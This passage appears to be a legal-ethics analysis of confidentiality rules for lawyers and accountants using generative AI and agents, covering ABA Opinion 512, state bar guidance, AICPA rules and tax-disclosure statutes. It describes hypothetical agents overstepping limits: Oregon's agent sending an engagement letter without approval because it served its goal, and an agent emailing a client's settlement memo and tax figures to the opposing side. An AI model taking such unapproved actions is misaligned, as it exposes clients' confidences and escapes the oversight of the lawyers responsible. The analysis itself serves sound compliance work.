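The first opinions on generative AI drew directly on the earlier cloud storage opinions. The Florida Bar's 2024 opinion lists among its authorities the New York and Iowa cloud opinions and Florida's own, Opinion 12-3. Comparing an AI vendor to a storage company works well for information sent to the vendor, which holds client data on its servers much as a storage company does. The comparison works less well when an agent acts on that data, for example by picking a document out of a client's file and emailing it to someone, which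 a storage company doesn't do.

### Opinion 512 and informed consent

On July 29, 2024, the ABA committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its main opinion on generative AI. The opinion covers tools that produce text, images or other content in response to a user's prompts. Its most contested passage concerns self-learning tools, which learn from what users enter.

Suppose a lawyer enters a client's confidential severance formula into such a tool. Months later, a colleague who represents a different employer asks the tool what severance is typical. The answer includes the first client's formula, and the colleague puts it in a letter to the other side without any way of knowing that it came from a client of her own firm. The committee pointed out that this could happen even if only one firm's lawyers used the tool, and concluded that lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering client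 information into a self-learning tool.

To get informed consent under Opinion 512, the lawyer must explain why the tool would help, what kinds of information it would receive, how other people might use that information against the client, and how likely later users are to see it. General language in an engagement letter isn't enough, because a client who reads that the firm "may use AI tools" doesn't learn which product the firm would use, whether that product keeps the data, or what the firm could do instead.

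A useful explanation could still be short. The lawyer might tell the client that a named product will search the client's correspondence, that the vendor stores the searched text for thirty days, that a few of the vendor's employees can see that text when investigating misuse, and that a paralegal could do the same search for a higher fee. The client could then agree, refuse or exclude certain files.

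Opinion 512 also repeats much of the cloud opinions' advice. Lawyers should read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or rely on someone who has. They should find out whether the vendor's confidentiality obligation is enforceable, whether the vendor will report a breach, and whether it keeps data after the contract ends. The consent requirement does not apply if the lawyer enters no client information, for example when asking for general ideas for structuring a contract.

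### Does implied authorization cover an AI vendor?

Zuva, an AI vendor, called the passage on self-learning tools the opinion's "most problematic and impactful section". Vendors have a commercial interest in easier rules, but there is a serious objection to the passage. Rule 1.6 also allows disclosure by implied authorization, and Opinion 512 concludes that the risk makes consent necessary without working out when implied authorization might apply.

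Law firms already give client documents to email hosts, copying services and companies that organize evidence for trial. They rarely ask each client first, and most clients would be surprised to be asked. If implied authorization lets a storage company hold a client's entire file, it should presumably also let an AI company process that file under equally strict terms. North Carolina's 2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1 takes roughly this approach. It allows lawyers to enter client information into an outside company's AI program once they are satisfied that the program is secure enough, and it doesn't generally require client consent.

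Opinion 512's reasoning is good for the tools it mainly addressed. When a vendor uses one client's documents to improve a product for everyone else, the client doesn't benefit, so the client can't have impliedly authorized that use.

The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that enterprise versions of AI tools typically prohibit the vendor from training on what users enter, while free consumer versions generally don't. Opinion 512's reason for requiring consent therefore mostly doesn't apply to a firm with an enterprise contract. The older Opinion 08-451 might still require consent, but its view depended on the firm's lack of control over the outsider, and a detailed contract with technical restrictions gives the firm some control.

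State bars have drawn the line in different places:

- The State Bar of California asks for informed consent where a tool may present "material risks to confidentiality or security".
- The Washington State Bar Association says that lawyers may not need to discuss a tool with the client at all if it is designed for law practice and its contract adequately protects confidentiality. Sensitive information may still call for a conversation or for consent.
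- The Alabama State Bar wants consent when confidentiality risks "cannot be eliminated". Taken literally, this would cover every tool, since no computer system is free of risk. But the same document asks lawyers to avoid entering identifiable information "unless adequate safeguards exist", which suggests a less absolute standard.

Washington's opinion isn't entirely consistent on this point. In one example, a lawyer called Lola uses an AI drafting tool that her firm bought and tested. She enters a client's confidential information without telling him, and the committee faults her for not getting his informed consent. The example doesn't mention the vendor's contract, so one could reconcile it with the general advice by assuming the contract was inadequate. Lola also used the tool for nearly everything in the case and had stopped checking its work carefully. A cautious Washington lawyer would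 probably tell the client anyway.

Even if a vendor keeps its promise not to train on client data, the danger that Opinion 512 describes remains, because the firm's own agent could carry information from one client's matter into another's. In the severance example, the formula could still reach the colleague if the tool searched the whole firm's files or kept notes from earlier tasks, and an agent may do both.

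Client consent is a poor remedy for this problem because an agent connected to a lawyer's mailbox can read messages about all of her clients, and one client's consent doesn't cover the others. The lawyer also can't tell a client in advance which documents the agent will open, because the agent chooses them as it works. The better view is that implied authorization usually allows a firm to give an agent with strong contractual protections access to the files it needs, unless the client has objected or the information is unusually sensitive. Implied authorization to access the files doesn't cover everything the agent might then do with them.

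### Who or what the lawyer supervises

Washington, Oregon, Alabama and California have all issued guidance that applies to AI agents, though they approach the subject in different ways. Washington's opinion defines AI to include agentic AI and even future "autonomous AI", but its examples all involve a lawyer who enters information into a tool or relies on what the tool drafts. Under its section on supervision, lawyers should train the people who use AI and evaluate the vendors who supply it, but the section doesn't separately discuss how to supervise a system that acts.

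Training still matters when firms use agents. In another Washington example, a senior partner introduces an AI research tool that her firm's technology department has checked for confidentiality. She sends everyone a short email on its basic functions and leaves further training to them. An associate then relies on false material from the tool, and the committee faults the partner for inadequate training and the lack of a clear policy. Buying a secure product didn't satisfy her duty to supervise. The same would apply to a firm that checked an agent's encryption but never told its lawyers that the agent could send email.

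The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), approved in February, began with a narrower question about chatbots that deal with the public for marketing and client intake. It first applies Rule 5.3, on nonlawyer assistance, to the vendor. Lawyers may need to check the vendor's references, credentials, security policies and hiring practices, and get specific confidentiality terms. They should also consider the other businesses whose software the vendor's product uses, because the product may send them information.

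Oregon then extends the rule to actions the software takes on its own. The committee imagines a lawyer who gives an AI system the goal of engaging a new client. The system creates one agent to collect information, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to update the firm's records. One of them might send the letter without the lawyer's approval because doing so would serve the goal. The recipient could reasonably believe that the lawyer now represented them. Because of the lawyer's supervisory duties under Rule 5.3, the committee considers it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for such autonomous actions.

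Alabama's bar also describes AI as "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistance" and compares a lawyer's responsibility for AI errors with responsibility for staff mistakes.

The State Bar of California avoids comparing AI systems to staff. It explains in a footnote that it uses "supervise" in the ordinary sense unless it is referring to the rules on supervising people, and that the duty of competence requires lawyers to supervise "technological agents". It applies those rules separately to the lawyers and staff who use the systems.

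These theories differ partly in how well they fit software. A lawyer can check a company's references and ask about its hiring, but neither step makes much sense for software. Testing an agent on sample files and limiting what it can open are closer to learning to use equipment competently. California's approach also avoids the argument about whether software can be a "person" under Rule 5.3, and it clearly covers a junior lawyer who manages nobody but runs an agent herself.

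It has a weakness, though, in California's own competence rule, which prohibits lawyers from intentionally, recklessly, repeatedly or with gross negligence failing to act competently. One ordinary careless mistake in setting up an agent might not violate that rule. Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts, which in principle is a stricter test. The gap may not matter much after a leak, because a California lawyer must also protect client confidences under a separate statute and Rule 1.6. It could matter if an official found a badly configured agent before anything had gone wrong.

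Comparing agents to staff can also overstate a lawyer's responsibility for what an agent does. The Oregon State Bar writes that a lawyer is "generally responsible" for a nonlawyer's conduct under its Rule 5.3(b). Model Rule 5.3(c) is narrower, and it may not apply to an agent's email if nobody at the firm learns of it in time to act. The useful part of Rule 5.3 for agents is therefore the duty to make reasonable efforts beforehand, which leads to much the same precautions as California's duty of competence.

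### What an agent may do without approval

The four bars differ more clearly on when an agent needs a person's approval. The Alabama State Bar uses the broadest language, saying that lawyers should not use agents on client matters without a documented human review checkpoint before "any action". Read literally, this would require approval even for harmless steps such as searching a folder or opening a file.

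Alabama's example suggests a narrower reading. In it, an agent notices that a new file has been opened, drafts a response to the other side's request for evidence, emails it to the client, records the filing deadline and updates the case system, without further input from the lawyer. The bar's chart comparing generative and agentic AI also gives emails, filings and calendar entries as examples of actions. It makes sense to put the checkpoint before steps like these, which affect other people or change the firm's records.

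California's restriction is more specific to confidentiality. Its guidance prohibits lawyers from letting an agent send client information outside the firm on its own "without appropriate safeguards and human review". Because the guidance requires both, a safeguard such as a filter that blocks some attachments doesn't replace review by a person, and a hurried click on an approval button may not be enough without other safeguards.

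The guidance requires a lawyer to review and approve each court document before transmission. For other external messages it refers only to "human review", so a trained paralegal could probably do it, and it leaves open whether every message must be reviewed before it goes out. Prior review of each message is the more natural reading, at least for messages that contain client information, because later review comes too late to protect the client. A firm might still argue that checking a sample is enough. A standard holiday closure notice contains no client information and would fall outside the restriction.

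The reviewer also has to see everything that will be sent. Someone who approved the text of a reminder without opening its attachment would have missed the riskier part of the message.

The State Bar of California also prohibits agents from making substantive legal determinations, giving legal advice, preparing and filing pleadings or otherwise acting as a client's representative unless a lawyer meaningfully supervises and reviews the work. Robert reports that under Florida's proposed opinion, agents should never carry out activities that call for a lawyer's own judgment, presumably even with a lawyer's approval.

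Approval before sending addresses only one way information can escape. California also tells lawyers to limit an agent's access to the firm's systems and warns that a badly configured agent may disclose information across matters. Oregon suggests isolating each client's information from other clients' and protecting it from unauthorized systems, including other chatbots. Neither bar explains how a small firm should do this with an ordinary shared document store. California accepts that lawyers may need help from technology or security experts, and it doesn't consider a vendor's general marketing assurances enough.

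The Alabama State Bar also advises firms to define in writing what an agent may do autonomously and to audit its activity logs regularly for errors and unauthorized actions. Writing down the limits makes a firm think about permissions before it connects the agent, and the audits can show whether the agent has stayed within those limits.

Alabama also reproduces ten proposed "commandments" for legal agents, which Steven Cordero published on the law firm Akerman's website in December 2025. Under two of them, an agent should not access nonpublic information unless the lawyer expressly directs it to, and should share such information only with the lawyer. These are sensible aims, but a written instruction to an AI model doesn't prevent it from doing something its permissions allow. Cordero accepts that such principles can't ensure compliance on their own, and the bar concludes that lawyers will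 always have to oversee these systems.

### Recording tools and the latest opinions

AI note-takers, which join a call, record and transcribe it, and produce a summary, raise some of the same problems. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-6, from December 2025, covers their use in client conversations and tells lawyers to get the client's consent before recording. The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (August 2026) covers conversations with people who aren't clients. Lawyers may record these with permission, but the committee cautioned that they shouldn't always do so, according to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*.

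A client who consents to a recording doesn't thereby consent to everything done with it afterward. Suppose a client and her lawyer stay on a video call after the other side has left, and discuss how much she would really accept. If the note-taker is still running and automatically sends its summary to everyone on the invitation, the other side receives that figure, which the client never agreed to share. A lawyer who asks for consent should therefore also know who receives the summary, where the vendor stores it and how to stop the recording.

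Florida's proposed opinion addresses part of this problem. Robert reports that it recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program rather than a person, and when an AI agent is recording their conversations with a lawyer.

Guideline 9D of the New York State Bar Association's October guidelines, on supervision, covers vendors and automated systems alongside nonlawyers. Guideline 9E, in the same group, covers agents separately. This arrangement is closer to Oregon's and Alabama's approach than to California's, although the association also recognizes, by giving agents their own guideline, that rules for staff and vendors don't cover everything about them.

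### What the opinions would ask about the misdirected file

The firm whose agent emailed client A's memo to the other side's accountant had only a general sentence about AI in its engagement letter. Under Opinion 512, that sentence would not count as informed consent to a self-learning tool. But the vendor's terms prohibit training on the firm's data, so the firm may not have needed consent just to let the agent read A's file. It would still have to show that it had checked the vendor's other terms, including how long the vendor keeps logs and who can read them. It would also need to know whether the agent could carry information from one matter to another.

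Even a client's full consent to the tool would not have covered the email, because agreeing that an agent may search her documents does not authorize it to give her settlement position to her opponent.

The lack of approval before sending is the firm's biggest problem. California's guidance prohibits letting an agent send client information outside the firm without human review, as this firm did. Alabama's guidance would call for a documented checkpoint, written limits on the agent's authority and log audits, and the firm appears to have had none of them. Oregon's advice to require approval addressed public-facing chatbots, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent that can search a client's entire file. This guidance would not bind a disciplinary authority, but it would help show that the risk was well known and that requiring approval was an ordinary precaution.

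Under Washington's opinion, one question would be whether the partner had trained the associate to use the agent. A harder question is whether the associate is responsible herself. Citing *In re Cross*, a 2021 decision of the state's supreme court, the committee explains that a lawyer who intends the act that reveals confidential information can violate Rule 1.6 without intending to reveal it. The associate intended the agent to send a reminder, but she didn't choose the memo or know that the agent would attach anything. She could therefore argue that the disclosure was inadvertent and that the test is whether she took reasonable precautions. This seems the better argument, but it might not succeed for a lawyer who deliberately gives an agent permission to send whatever it selects.

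The firm must also tell A. The main authority is Rule 1.4, which requires lawyers to keep clients informed so that they can make decisions about their case. ABA Formal Opinion 95-398, issued in 1995, concluded that if an outside computer company reveals a client's confidential information, the lawyer must tell the client when the disclosure is likely to affect the client's position or the outcome of the matter. A's case clearly meets this test, because knowing the lowest sum A would accept could change the other side's next offer.

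Opinion 483 leads to the same result. It defines a data breach to include an event in which material confidential information is "misappropriated, destroyed or otherwise compromised". The memo was certainly compromised, although the committee was thinking mainly of cyberattacks and no outsider broke into this firm's systems. The firm could not avoid the duty by calling the event a software error, because Formal Opinion 481, also from 2018, requires lawyers to tell a current client about their own material errors. An error is material if it is reasonably likely to harm the client or would reasonably make the client consider ending the representation.

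The firm needs to find out what happened before it can give A a full account. Opinion 483 requires reasonable steps to stop a breach and investigate it, which here means suspending the agent's permission to send, preserving its logs and checking what else it has sent. If the logs show that other clients' documents went to the wrong people in earlier weeks, the firm would have to consider notifying those clients too. The ABA committee found no general duty under the Model Rules to notify former clients of a breach, though other laws or an agreement with the client may require notice.

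The firm should contact A before it finishes investigating, because A may be about to respond to an offer. It should explain that the agent sent the memo, who received it, what it contained, and what the firm has done to get it back. If the accountant has promised to delete the memo, the firm should tell A that too, but the promise doesn't remove the need for notice, because someone may already have read the memo or passed it on.

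A can then decide whether to change the settlement strategy, ask the court to help recover the memo or hire another firm. A may also have a claim against the firm, which gives the lawyers a personal interest in how A responds. They should consider whether they can continue to represent A and should suggest that A get independent advice about any claim. The firm must also deal with the tax figures in the memo under a separate federal statute, which applies to the firm as the preparer of A's return.

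## The rules that bind accountants and tax preparers

The federal statute that protects A's tax figures applies to people who prepare returns for pay, so it covers law firms as well as accounting firms. Certified public accountants (CPAs) must also follow the conduct rules of the state boards of accountancy that license them. Many boards base these rules on the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a private membership body that also disciplines its own members. Accountants have no general equivalent of attorney-client privilege, so their clients rely mainly on the duty of confidentiality to protect what they tell them.

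### The AICPA's confidentiality rule

Under rule 1.700.001, the main confidentiality rule in the AICPA's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2024), an accountant who serves clients "shall not disclose any confidential client information without the specific consent of the client." The exceptions cover matters such as subpoenas, reviews of the accountant's practice and professional investigations. Unlike the lawyers' Rule 1.6, this one-sentence prohibition doesn't mention implied authorization or reasonable efforts.

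The rule covers less information than the lawyers' duty because the code defines confidential client information as information obtained from the client that isn't available to the public. The rule wouldn't cover the restaurant owner's old tax lien, which a lawyer must keep confidential even though it is in county records.

Under a literal reading of the confidentiality rule, an accountant whose AI agent emails a client's ledger to the wrong person has disclosed it without consent, however carefully the agent was set up. But where no official interpretation addresses a situation, the code directs accountants to identify threats to compliance and apply safeguards. An accountant then violates the rule if they "cannot demonstrate that safeguards were applied" that eliminated significant threats or reduced them to an acceptable level. This suggests that an accountant who can demonstrate good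 safeguards has a defense, though the code doesn't guarantee one.

The word "demonstrate" means that the accountant has to show the safeguards were adequate, whereas a disciplinary authority generally has to prove that a lawyer's efforts were unreasonable. An accounting firm that tested its agent on dummy files and kept the results is therefore in a much better position than one that was equally careful but wrote nothing down.

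The code also allows the AICPA to hold a member responsible for the acts of "all persons associated with the member" whom the member can control. This is broader than Model Rule 5.3(c), which holds a supervising lawyer responsible only if the lawyer ordered, ratified or knew about the conduct. The word "persons" is a poor fit for an AI agent, as is "person" in Rule 5.3.

### Vendors, contracts and telling the client

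Interpretation 1.700.040 covers third-party service providers, the accounting codes' term for outside people or companies that help serve clients. Before giving a provider confidential information, an accountant should either get the client's specific consent or sign a contract that requires the provider to keep the information confidential. An accountant who relies on a contract should also get reasonable assurance that the provider has procedures to prevent unauthorized release.

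A small practice that wants an agent to sort its clients' receipts can send them to the vendor without asking each client, provided that the contract requires the vendor to keep them confidential and the practice has checked the vendor's security, for example by reading a recent independent audit. Neither the contract nor the check is enough alone. How much checking the accountant must do depends on the circumstances, including how much the vendor has published about its controls.

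For accountants, this settles whether giving data to an AI vendor always requires the client's consent, a question on which the state bars disagree.

Under interpretation 1.150.040, an accountant who may use a third-party service provider should tell the client so, preferably in writing, before disclosing anything to the provider. If the client objects, the accountant must either manage without the provider or decline the engagement. The accountant doesn't have to give this notice for what the code calls "administrative support services", such as record storage, software application hosting and transmitting electronic tax returns.

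An AI agent does part of the accountant's professional work when it decides how to classify a client's transactions. For example, it might classify a $9,000 payment to a builder as a repair, which the client can usually deduct at once, rather than an improvement, which the client must write off over years. The vendor of such an agent is doing more than hosting software. A vendor could better argue that it only hosts software if its program keeps a ledger online while the accountant makes every entry. An agent that only puts bank statements into the right client folders is closer to record storage.

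A general-purpose agent with access to a mailbox might do both in one morning, and the accountant can't be sure which it will do. Telling clients is sensible, since the notice takes a sentence or two. An accountant who relies on the administrative exception should still get the contract, because the exception appears in the interpretation about telling clients, not in the one about confidentiality.

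Neither interpretation covers a firm's own agent that attaches one client's payroll to an email for another client. The nearest provision concerns competing clients. If an accountant serves two bakeries and knows both their profit margins, the code recommends emphasizing the confidentiality rule to the firm's employees and the affected clients. If an agent can search both bakeries' files, the firm would also need to separate the files.

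### What counts as disclosure and use

Two sections of the Internal Revenue Code protect tax return information. Section 7216 imposes criminal penalties, and section 6713 imposes civil penalties. Both apply to people in the business of preparing income tax returns or providing services connected with preparing them, and to anyone who prepares a return for pay.

The regulations under section 7216 define tax return preparers broadly. In an example from the Treasury Department's *Penalty for disclosure or use of tax return information*, a bank employs one person to collect clients' information, another to prepare the returns, a secretary to type them and an assistant to file them electronically. All four are tax return preparers, and so is a company that develops software for preparing or filing returns. A company whose AI agent handles email for all kinds of businesses may not be one, because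 the regulations exclude services that only incidentally relate to tax preparation.

Tax return information includes anything the client or someone else supplies for the return, even the client's name and address, and anything the preparer derives from it while preparing the return. It also includes statistics that can't identify anyone, so a vendor that strips the names from returns before training a model on them is still using tax return information. The same information isn't covered if the preparer obtained it for another purpose. If a client gives her accountant her salary for a mortgage application and again for her tax return, the statute protects only the figure she gave for the return, although the AICPA's rule protects both.

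The Treasury Department defines disclosure as making tax return information known "to any person in any manner whatever". It defines use as referring to or relying on the information "as the basis to take or permit an action". A firm can therefore break the law even if the data never leaves the firm. If an accountant asks an agent to search last year's returns for clients who might buy an insurance policy the firm sells, the firm is using tax return information for something other than preparing returns and needs those clients' consent.

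It is less clear whether a firm discloses information by letting a vendor's AI model process it. One could argue that figures stored briefly on the vendor's server, and read by no employee, never become "known" to the company. AI Lab Library's *AI in Tax Practice* (2026), a self-published study guide, reported in June that no IRS ruling, notice or FAQ directly addressed this question. But the words "in any manner whatever" are broad enough that a firm should assume it is making a disclosure and look for an exception.

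### Exceptions for other preparers and contractors

Most of the current exceptions date from the IRS's *Guidance Necessary To Facilitate Electronic Tax Administration* (2008), which updated the section 7216 regulations. Employees of the same firm in the United States may share a client's information to prepare that client's return. A preparer may also give information to another preparer in the United States who helps with the return, as long as the recipient doesn't make "substantive determinations" that affect the tax owed. A substantive determination involves analyzing, interpreting or applying the law.

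An agent that decides whether a client's spare bedroom qualifies as a home office is making a substantive tax determination, because it applies the law to facts. Reading wages off a scanned form and putting them in the right box involves no such determination. AI Lab Library's *Regulatory Foundation, Our Actual Obligations When Using AI on Client Work* makes the same distinction. It would let a contractually bound vendor in the United States process returns without client consent if the vendor isn't making substantive tax determinations.

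The line is hard to apply to software, though. Ordinary tax programs apply the law when they work out whether a client's income is too high for a credit, and accountants don't think the software company has given tax advice. An accountant could say the same of an agent that suggests a home office deduction, because the accountant decides whether to accept it. This argument is fair if the accountant reviews the suggestion, but much weaker if the agent completes the return and files it without review.

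Another exception covers contractors who program, maintain, repair, test or procure equipment or software used in tax preparation. The preparer may disclose only what the contractor needs for the job, and must make sure that every individual who will receive the information gets a written notice explaining sections 7216 and 6713 and their penalties. The exception fits an engineer who opens a client's return to diagnose a crash, but it fits less well when an AI model processes returns as its ordinary function.

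Contractors who receive information this way become tax return preparers, so the penalties apply to them too. According to the Journal of Accountancy, companies that count as preparers only because they provide auxiliary services to another preparer may not use the information they receive to build their own lists of taxpayers.

Under an exception that other preparers lack, lawyers and accountants may use a client's tax return information to provide that client with other legal or accounting services, and may share it with colleagues in their firm for that purpose. For example, a lawyer who prepares a client's return can consult it when drafting the client's will.

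### Consent, and preparers abroad

If no exception applies, the preparer must get the client's written consent before disclosing the information, and can't get it retroactively. The consent must identify the preparer, the client, the information, the purpose and the recipient, and the client must sign and date it. It lasts one year unless it specifies another period. It must also be voluntary, so a preparer generally can't refuse to serve a client who withholds it. The regulations allow a refusal, however, when the disclosure would be to another preparer who will help with the return.

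For individual income tax returns, the IRS prescribes some of the wording of the client's consent and requires the consent to be a separate document. A corporation or partnership can consent in an engagement letter if the letter contains the required details.

A tax consent can fail simply because it omits a recipient's name, whereas informed consent under Opinion 512 depends on how well the lawyer explained the risks. Agents make such omissions more likely because they choose their own tools. Suppose a client consents to disclosure to the company that makes a firm's tax agent. While working on her foreign income, the agent sends her salary and her employer's name to a currency service run by another company. Her consent doesn't cover that company, and the accountant may not learn of the transfer unless someone checks the log.

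The rules are stricter when information leaves the country. A firm needs the client's consent even to send information to its own employees abroad. It usually must mask the Social Security number on an individual's return before sending the return to a preparer overseas. It may leave the number visible only if the client consents and both the firm and the overseas preparer maintain data protection safeguards that meet IRS requirements.

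If a vendor's engineers can open an AI agent's logs from another country, a firm that lets tax return information into those logs probably needs its clients' consent, even if the vendor promises to store the data in the United States. Before connecting the agent, the firm should therefore find out where the people with access are, as well as where the servers are.

### Penalties when an agent makes a mistake

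The U.S. Code's *Disclosure or use of information by preparers of returns* makes it a misdemeanor for tax preparers to "knowingly or recklessly" disclose or misuse information they receive to prepare a return. Section 6713 does not include those words.

| | Section 7216 (criminal) | Section 6713 (civil) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault required | Knowledge or recklessness | None stated |
| Ordinary maximum | $1,000 fine, a year in prison, or both | $250 per disclosure or use, up to $10,000 a year |
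| Connected with identity theft | Fine rises to $100,000 | $1,000 per disclosure or use, up to $50,000 a year |

Suppose a firm tests an agent thoroughly and then lets it send finished tax returns to clients. The agent sends Maria Lopez's return to another client with the same name. Nobody at the firm knew this would happen or had much reason to expect it, so section 7216 doesn't apply, but section 6713 does, and the penalty is $250.

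The answer changes if the agent had already misdirected two returns that week and the partner left it running because the filing deadline was close. Neither section defines recklessness, but in criminal law it usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. A prosecutor could make that case against this partner, but it would be harder to make against one who never learned that the agent could send email, because that ignorance looks more like carelessness.

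A preparer has one argument, a weak one, for avoiding even the $250 penalty under section 6713. The introductory summary of the Treasury Department's regulation describes that section as a penalty for disclosures that "constitute a violation of section 7216", which would seem to mean that the penalty requires knowledge or recklessness. But Congress put that requirement in section 7216 and not in section 6713, and a regulation's summary can't amend a statute.

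The civil penalty is small. If an agent sends forty clients' returns to the wrong people and the IRS counts each return as one disclosure, the firm reaches the $10,000 annual maximum, and sending four hundred would not increase the penalty. A firm that compared only this penalty with the cost of having someone check outgoing email might well decide not to check.

### Guidance on AI from the IRS and the AICPA

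The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility published an alert on generative AI on June 24, 2026. Peck's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* describes it as the office's first guidance on the subject and says it creates no new AI-specific duties. The alert mostly explains how AI use falls under Circular 230, the Treasury regulations that govern lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS.

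The alert, reprinted in full in *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026), has a short passage on confidentiality. Practitioners must use only "secure, enterprise-approved AI" with client data. The office warns that a program may reuse one client's data when answering a question about another. It adds that some programs can make discretionary decisions without human interaction, which describes an agent fairly well. But its remedy is careful review of the documents AI produces, which wouldn't stop an agent from sending one. The alert cites sections 7216 and 6713 without explaining whether giving data to an AI vendor is a disclosure or which exception would cover it.

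The disciplinary provisions quoted in the alert require much more fault than section 6713. Circular 230 prohibits willful unauthorized disclosure of tax return information. It also requires the people in charge of a firm's tax practice to take reasonable steps to ensure adequate procedures. They face discipline only if they act willfully, recklessly or with gross incompetence, and only in connection with a pattern of violations. One misdirected return would rarely meet either test.

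*IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Valdez, 2026) reports that IRS employees must not put sensitive taxpayer data into generative AI tools. The agency allows private practitioners to do so if the tool is secure. The difference is defensible because taxpayers can choose their accountant but not their tax authority. Still, the stricter rule for employees suggests that the IRS takes the risk seriously.

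More guidance is likely. The IRS Advisory Council, which issued its annual report on November 18, wants the agency to revisit its AI guidance and add more on protecting taxpayer information, according to The Tax Adviser. The AICPA's objections to the June alert have concerned fees, specifically the suggestion that practitioners should pass AI savings on to clients. Mark Koziel, the AICPA's chief executive, says in The Tax Adviser's *AICPA seeks IRS clarity on AI guidelines, CPA fees* that this language is not authoritative. The office has since said it will issue further guidance on AI and fees.

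In *Accounting ethics in the age of AI* (Journal of Accountancy, August 2026), the AICPA's ethics staff say that before "pasting client data into any AI system", accountants should ask whether the data is confidential, whether they need consent and whether third parties could see it. These are good questions for someone using a chatbot, but the article doesn't discuss agents.

Accountants have detailed statutes, with prescribed forms and dollar penalties for unauthorized disclosure, while lawyers have broad standards. But accountants have much less advice about AI agents than lawyers get from the bars of California, Oregon and Alabama. They will find little from the IRS or in the AICPA's article about when an agent should stop and ask.

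### Tax standards and the Safeguards Rule

AICPA members who do tax work must also follow the AICPA's Statements on Standards for Tax Services, as must CPAs who do tax work in states that have adopted them. The version in force since January 1, 2024 includes standards on data protection (section 1.3) and on reliance on tools, expressly including AI (section 1.4). Members should make reasonable efforts to safeguard taxpayer data, including data they share with outside hosts. They remain responsible for the final work, whatever tool they used.

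The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethical standards in data protection and reliance on tools* applies the standards to three hypothetical cases. In one, a CPA wants to use tax planning software with an AI tool that needs the client's latest return. The CPA masks the taxpayer identification number before uploading the return, asks clients to redact whatever the work doesn't require, and does some calculations independently to check the software's. Masking is also a good precaution with agents, because an agent can't leak a number that the firm never stored.

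Other factors in those cases would be less useful for evaluating an agent. The Tax Adviser gives weight to whether a tool is subscription-based and well reviewed by other CPAs. Reviews can show that a product calculates tax correctly, but they reveal little about what an agent will do in a particular office, because that depends on which folders the firm connected and whether anyone turned on the approval setting.

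The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, requires tax preparers to have a written information security plan. The IRS reminded practitioners of this in *How to Be a Careful WISP(er)* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sets out the details in its Safeguards Rule, which treats businesses that prepare individuals' tax returns as financial institutions.

The rule is more concrete than either profession's ethics code. A firm must give each user access only to the customer information they need for their work. It must also log what users do, encrypt customer information, and put someone qualified in charge of security. The firm must choose vendors that can protect the data, require them by contract to do so, and reassess them periodically. Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the paperwork, but they must still restrict access and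 oversee their vendors.

A firm that connects an agent to its whole document store will struggle to comply with the access requirement. An agent that collects missing receipts from clients needs a list of what is missing and the clients' email addresses, not seven years of returns. The rule was written with employees and contractors in mind, but an agent working through an employee's account has the same access as the employee, including any access the employee shouldn't have.

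Since May 2024, firms have also had to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired unencrypted information on at least 500 consumers without those consumers' authorization. The rule covers accidental disclosures as well as hacks, so a firm has to report it if an agent emails a spreadsheet of 600 clients' Social Security numbers and the wrong person opens it. State notification laws may apply to far smaller leaks.

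### The international code

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code that professional bodies in many countries adopt or adapt. The code matters to American firms with operations abroad. The AICPA doesn't discipline members practicing in another country for departing from its rules if they follow that country's professional rules. It also requires foreign accountants who work on part of an American group audit to meet at least the IESBA code's ethics requirements.

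IESBA issued technology-related revisions to its code in 2023, and the main ones took effect in December 2024. Under the revised confidentiality provisions, accountants should protect information throughout its collection, use, transfer, storage, dissemination and lawful destruction. Covering each stage suits agents better than a simple ban on disclosure, because an agent may copy a client's figures into a working file, a log and a draft, and each copy needs protecting and eventually deleting. The code also requires accountants to be alert to possible inadvertent disclosure.

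Under other revisions, an accountant who intends to rely on the output of technology must decide whether doing so is appropriate. Factors to consider include whether the technology has been properly tested and whether the accountant understands it well enough. As with the drafts in California, this requirement works better for a calculation that someone can check than for an email that has already been sent.

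### The misdirected file under these rules

The law firm that represents A also prepares A's tax return, so it is a tax return preparer even though most of its work is legal. The figures that A supplied for the unfiled return remained tax return information after the associate copied them into the memo. Copying them was lawful because lawyers may use a client's tax information to provide other legal services to that client, such as working out the tax on a settlement.

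Sending them to the other side's accountant was a disclosure that no exception covers. The accountant may well be a tax return preparer in the United States, but the exception for other preparers applies only when the recipient is helping with a return, and this accountant was working for A's opponent. The sentence about AI tools in A's engagement letter isn't valid consent because it doesn't specify a recipient, purpose or information. A client who files an individual return would also have had to sign a separate form.

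Nobody at the firm knew that the agent would attach the memo, so a criminal case would depend on proving recklessness. It would probably fail, because the firm seems never to have thought about the approval setting, and a person can't consciously ignore a risk they never noticed. The civil penalty doesn't depend on what anyone noticed, but for one email about one client it would be $250, far less than A may lose in the settlement.

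If the vendor's log includes A's tax figures, the firm may have separately disclosed them to the vendor before the agent sent anything. Because the vendor sells a general-purpose agent, it may not count as a preparer, and running the agent isn't clearly the kind of software maintenance that the contractor exception covers. The firm could face a second $250 penalty. Unlike the email, logging may have caused the same kind of disclosure for every tax client whose files the agent opened.

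The Safeguards Rule probably adds no requirements here. The email concerned one person, below the 500-person threshold, and a federal appeals court held in 2005 that the FTC could not regulate practicing lawyers as financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. It is less certain whether a law firm's tax preparation counts as practicing law for this purpose.

If an accounting firm had sent the memo, its engagement letter would have helped a little more. The AICPA asks accountants only to tell clients that they may use a third-party service provider, and a general sentence about AI tools might satisfy that. The vendor's promise not to train on the firm's data would not have been enough, because the firm also needed a confidentiality agreement and some assurance about the vendor's procedures. It would then have had to show what safeguards it had applied to outgoing email, and it would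 have had little evidence of any because the approval point was switched off.

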